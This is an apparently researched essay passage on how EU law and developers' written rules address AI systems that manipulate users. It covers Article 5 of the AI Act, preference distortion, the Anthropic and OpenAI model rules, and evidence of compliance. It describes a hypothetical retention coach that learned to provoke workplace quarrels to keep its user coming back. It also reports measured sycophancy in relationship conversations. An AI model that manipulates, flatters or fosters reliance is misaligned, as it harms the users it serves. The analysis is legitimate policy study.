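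Together, the five constraints would distinguish between the two coaches better than a budget could. But Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure most of these quantities and where to set the limits, and they present the list as one possible set. They also accept that someone must first make a moral judgment about which changes count as improvements, which the formulas can organise but not replace.

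### What European law prohibits

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans particular practices rather than limiting how much AI may change users. Companies that break these bans face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, shows the text as the EU amended it in July 2026. The amendments added bans on certain sexual images and child abuse material but kept the ban on manipulation.

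That ban, in Article 5(1)(a), applies only when four conditions are all met. Someone must put an AI system on the market, put it into service or use it. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must have the aim or effect of "materially distorting the behaviour" of people by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made. This must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to someone else.

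The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain how the Commission interprets these conditions, although they do not bind the courts. In the Commission's view, the ban can apply even if no human intends the manipulation. An AI may learn manipulative techniques from its training data (the Commission cites Carroll and colleagues on this) or because training on human feedback rewards them. The ban also covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist. Here the Commission is closer to Benn and Lazar than to philosophers who think manipulation must be hidden.

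Ordinary coaching would not fall under the ban. The practice coach gives Maya advice and exercises that she understands, which is at most lawful persuasion. The Commission gives a far more extreme example of an unlawful well-being chatbot, one that exploits users' weaknesses to push them into dangerous habits, such as exercising without rest or water, until someone suffers a heart attack or another serious health problem.

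The retention coach is harder to judge. It has learned to stir up quarrels, its maker took no steps to prevent this, and Maya now makes complaints she would not otherwise have made. That could meet the first three conditions, but strained relations at work are probably not significant harm. A regulator would have a much stronger case if Maya or Daniel lost their job or became seriously depressed. Harm to Daniel would count because the ban, unlike the philosophical tests of Maya's own complaint, covers harm to other people.

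Small harms to many people are also unlikely to qualify. The Commission lists the number of people affected, how long the harm lasts and whether it builds up over time as factors to consider, but says the effect on individuals must always be significant. A drop of 0.2 SD in social satisfaction would therefore probably be lawful even if it affected a hundred million people.

Article 5(1)(b) gives extra protection to people whose age, disability or specific social or economic situation makes them vulnerable. An AI that exploits such a vulnerability can break the law even if it does not impair their ability to make an informed decision, but it must still distort behaviour and be likely to cause significant harm. This protection is relevant to programs like Noora, whose users include autistic people and children as young as 11. Teaching them to reply to bad news does not exploit them, but a coach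 that used their trust to sell them expensive products might. The Commission says loneliness alone does not qualify someone for this protection, because anyone can experience it, so a lonely adult would have to rely on the general ban.

The Act also puts few duties on private users. Its rules for those who deploy AI normally do not cover a man who sends his date manipulative messages written by a chatbot, because he is using the chatbot for personal purposes. The company that supplies the chatbot must still take reasonable steps against uses that the Act prohibits.

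### Whether the law should protect preferences

*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) argues that the ban should cover preferences as well as behaviour. The paper responded to the European Parliament's draft of June 2023, but the text in force still refers to behaviour. It argues that the two cannot be separated, because a system that learns what people like adapts to them, the adaptation changes what they do, and what they do changes what they like. An AI could also distort someone's preferences now and cause harmful behaviour much later, when the behaviour would be hard to trace to the distortion.

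The retention coach illustrates this gap. For months, it may only lower Maya's opinion of people who avoid conflict, which gives a regulator no decision to examine. When she finally copies a manager into a complaint, she is acting on what she now values, so the decision looks like her own.

The Commission's interpretation closes part of the gap. The Commission considers interference with how people form opinions and beliefs relevant to whether they can decide freely, and regulators can act before harm occurs if it is reasonably likely. It also says that people must understand the AI's possible effects on their behaviour to make an informed decision, much as Franklin and colleagues had recommended. But a regulator must still connect the technique to a distorted decision, and that decision to significant harm.

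Covering preferences directly would create its own problems. Franklin and colleagues define a preference as any mental process, conscious or not, that makes someone like or dislike something. By that definition, a music service changes preferences whenever it introduces someone to jazz. Franklin and colleagues would ban only purposeful and material manipulation or distortion, which excludes most such cases. But before imposing a large fine for distorting a preference, a court would need some idea of what the person would have wanted otherwise, which is again Kanwal and Tran's baseline problem.

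A sensible compromise would be for the law to cover preferences but keep the condition of significant harm. Regulators could then act earlier, for example when a companion app is making people want to cut off everyone else but none of them has yet done so. Without that condition, the law could cover the retention coach more easily, but officials would have to decide which changes in adults' preferences to allow, and the evidence is rarely good enough for that.

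### What developers tell their models to do

Developers' own rules cover more of ordinary coaching than the law does. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes the values and conduct the company wants from its model. Anthropic asks Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was influencing them, Anthropic treats that as a sign that something has gone wrong.

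Anthropic accepts users relying on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the company says the situation is different if they want to improve their own abilities. Maya has said she wants to become more direct, so by this standard Claude should help her practise instead of writing every message to Daniel. When people turn to Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants it to give that support and also to care that they have other sources.

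OpenAI sets out its rules in the *Model Spec*, which it revises often. In the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), the company committed to not allowing its models to be used for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a section added at the same time, called "Respect real-world ties". The section discourages language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance, with examples about emotional closeness, relationship advice and loneliness. OpenAI placed it at the "root" level, so neither users nor the businesses that build on its models can override it.

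OpenAI goes further for teenagers in *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*, which includes a commitment to encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help. In August 2026, the company clarified its guidance on how models should relate to teenagers. *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, published by the software-tracking site Releasebot, records a further revision on 29 October 2026 that included clearer guidance on memory and personalisation.

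Anthropic and OpenAI would agree about most users, but their approaches could differ for someone who has thought it over and is content to have a chatbot as their main confidant. Anthropic's standard gives weight to that person's considered view, though Claude should still care about their other relationships. OpenAI's root-level section gives the person less say because users cannot waive it. This protects people whose contentment comes from the chatbot's influence, but it also overrules people who know what they want.

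OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a principle that also bears directly on the retention coach. Under "No other objectives", the company intends to optimise responses for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". A coach that OpenAI trained to maximise return visits would plainly break this principle. It is less clear how the principle would apply if another business built the coach on OpenAI's model and kept whichever instructions brought users back most often. Each reply might satisfy the rules while the advice as a whole grew harsher.

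### Evidence that models follow the rules

OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that the models in its products did not yet fully reflect its Model Spec. Anthropic says that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution's ideals, and promises to disclose differences, for example in the system cards it publishes with new models.

Published measurements cover only part of the rules. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, announced early results on how well its models followed the document across a broad range of situations. The section on real-world ties came eight months later, so those results cannot show whether models follow it. Anthropic's finding that Claude was sycophantic in 25% of relationship conversations is more informative, because the conversations took place in March and April 2026, after the constitution appeared. It suggests that a written rule against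 flattery had not been enough to prevent it. The romantic scripts that Sharma and colleagues found date from December 2025, before Anthropic published this constitution, so they do not test it.

Reliance is harder to test than flattery. A reviewer can read one reply and judge whether it discourages Maya from calling a friend, but reliance may develop over months of replies that are each reasonable, so only long follow-up would reveal it. An auditor checking the promise not to reward unhelpful time on the site would have to see what the company rewards in training, which records of Maya's conversations would not show.
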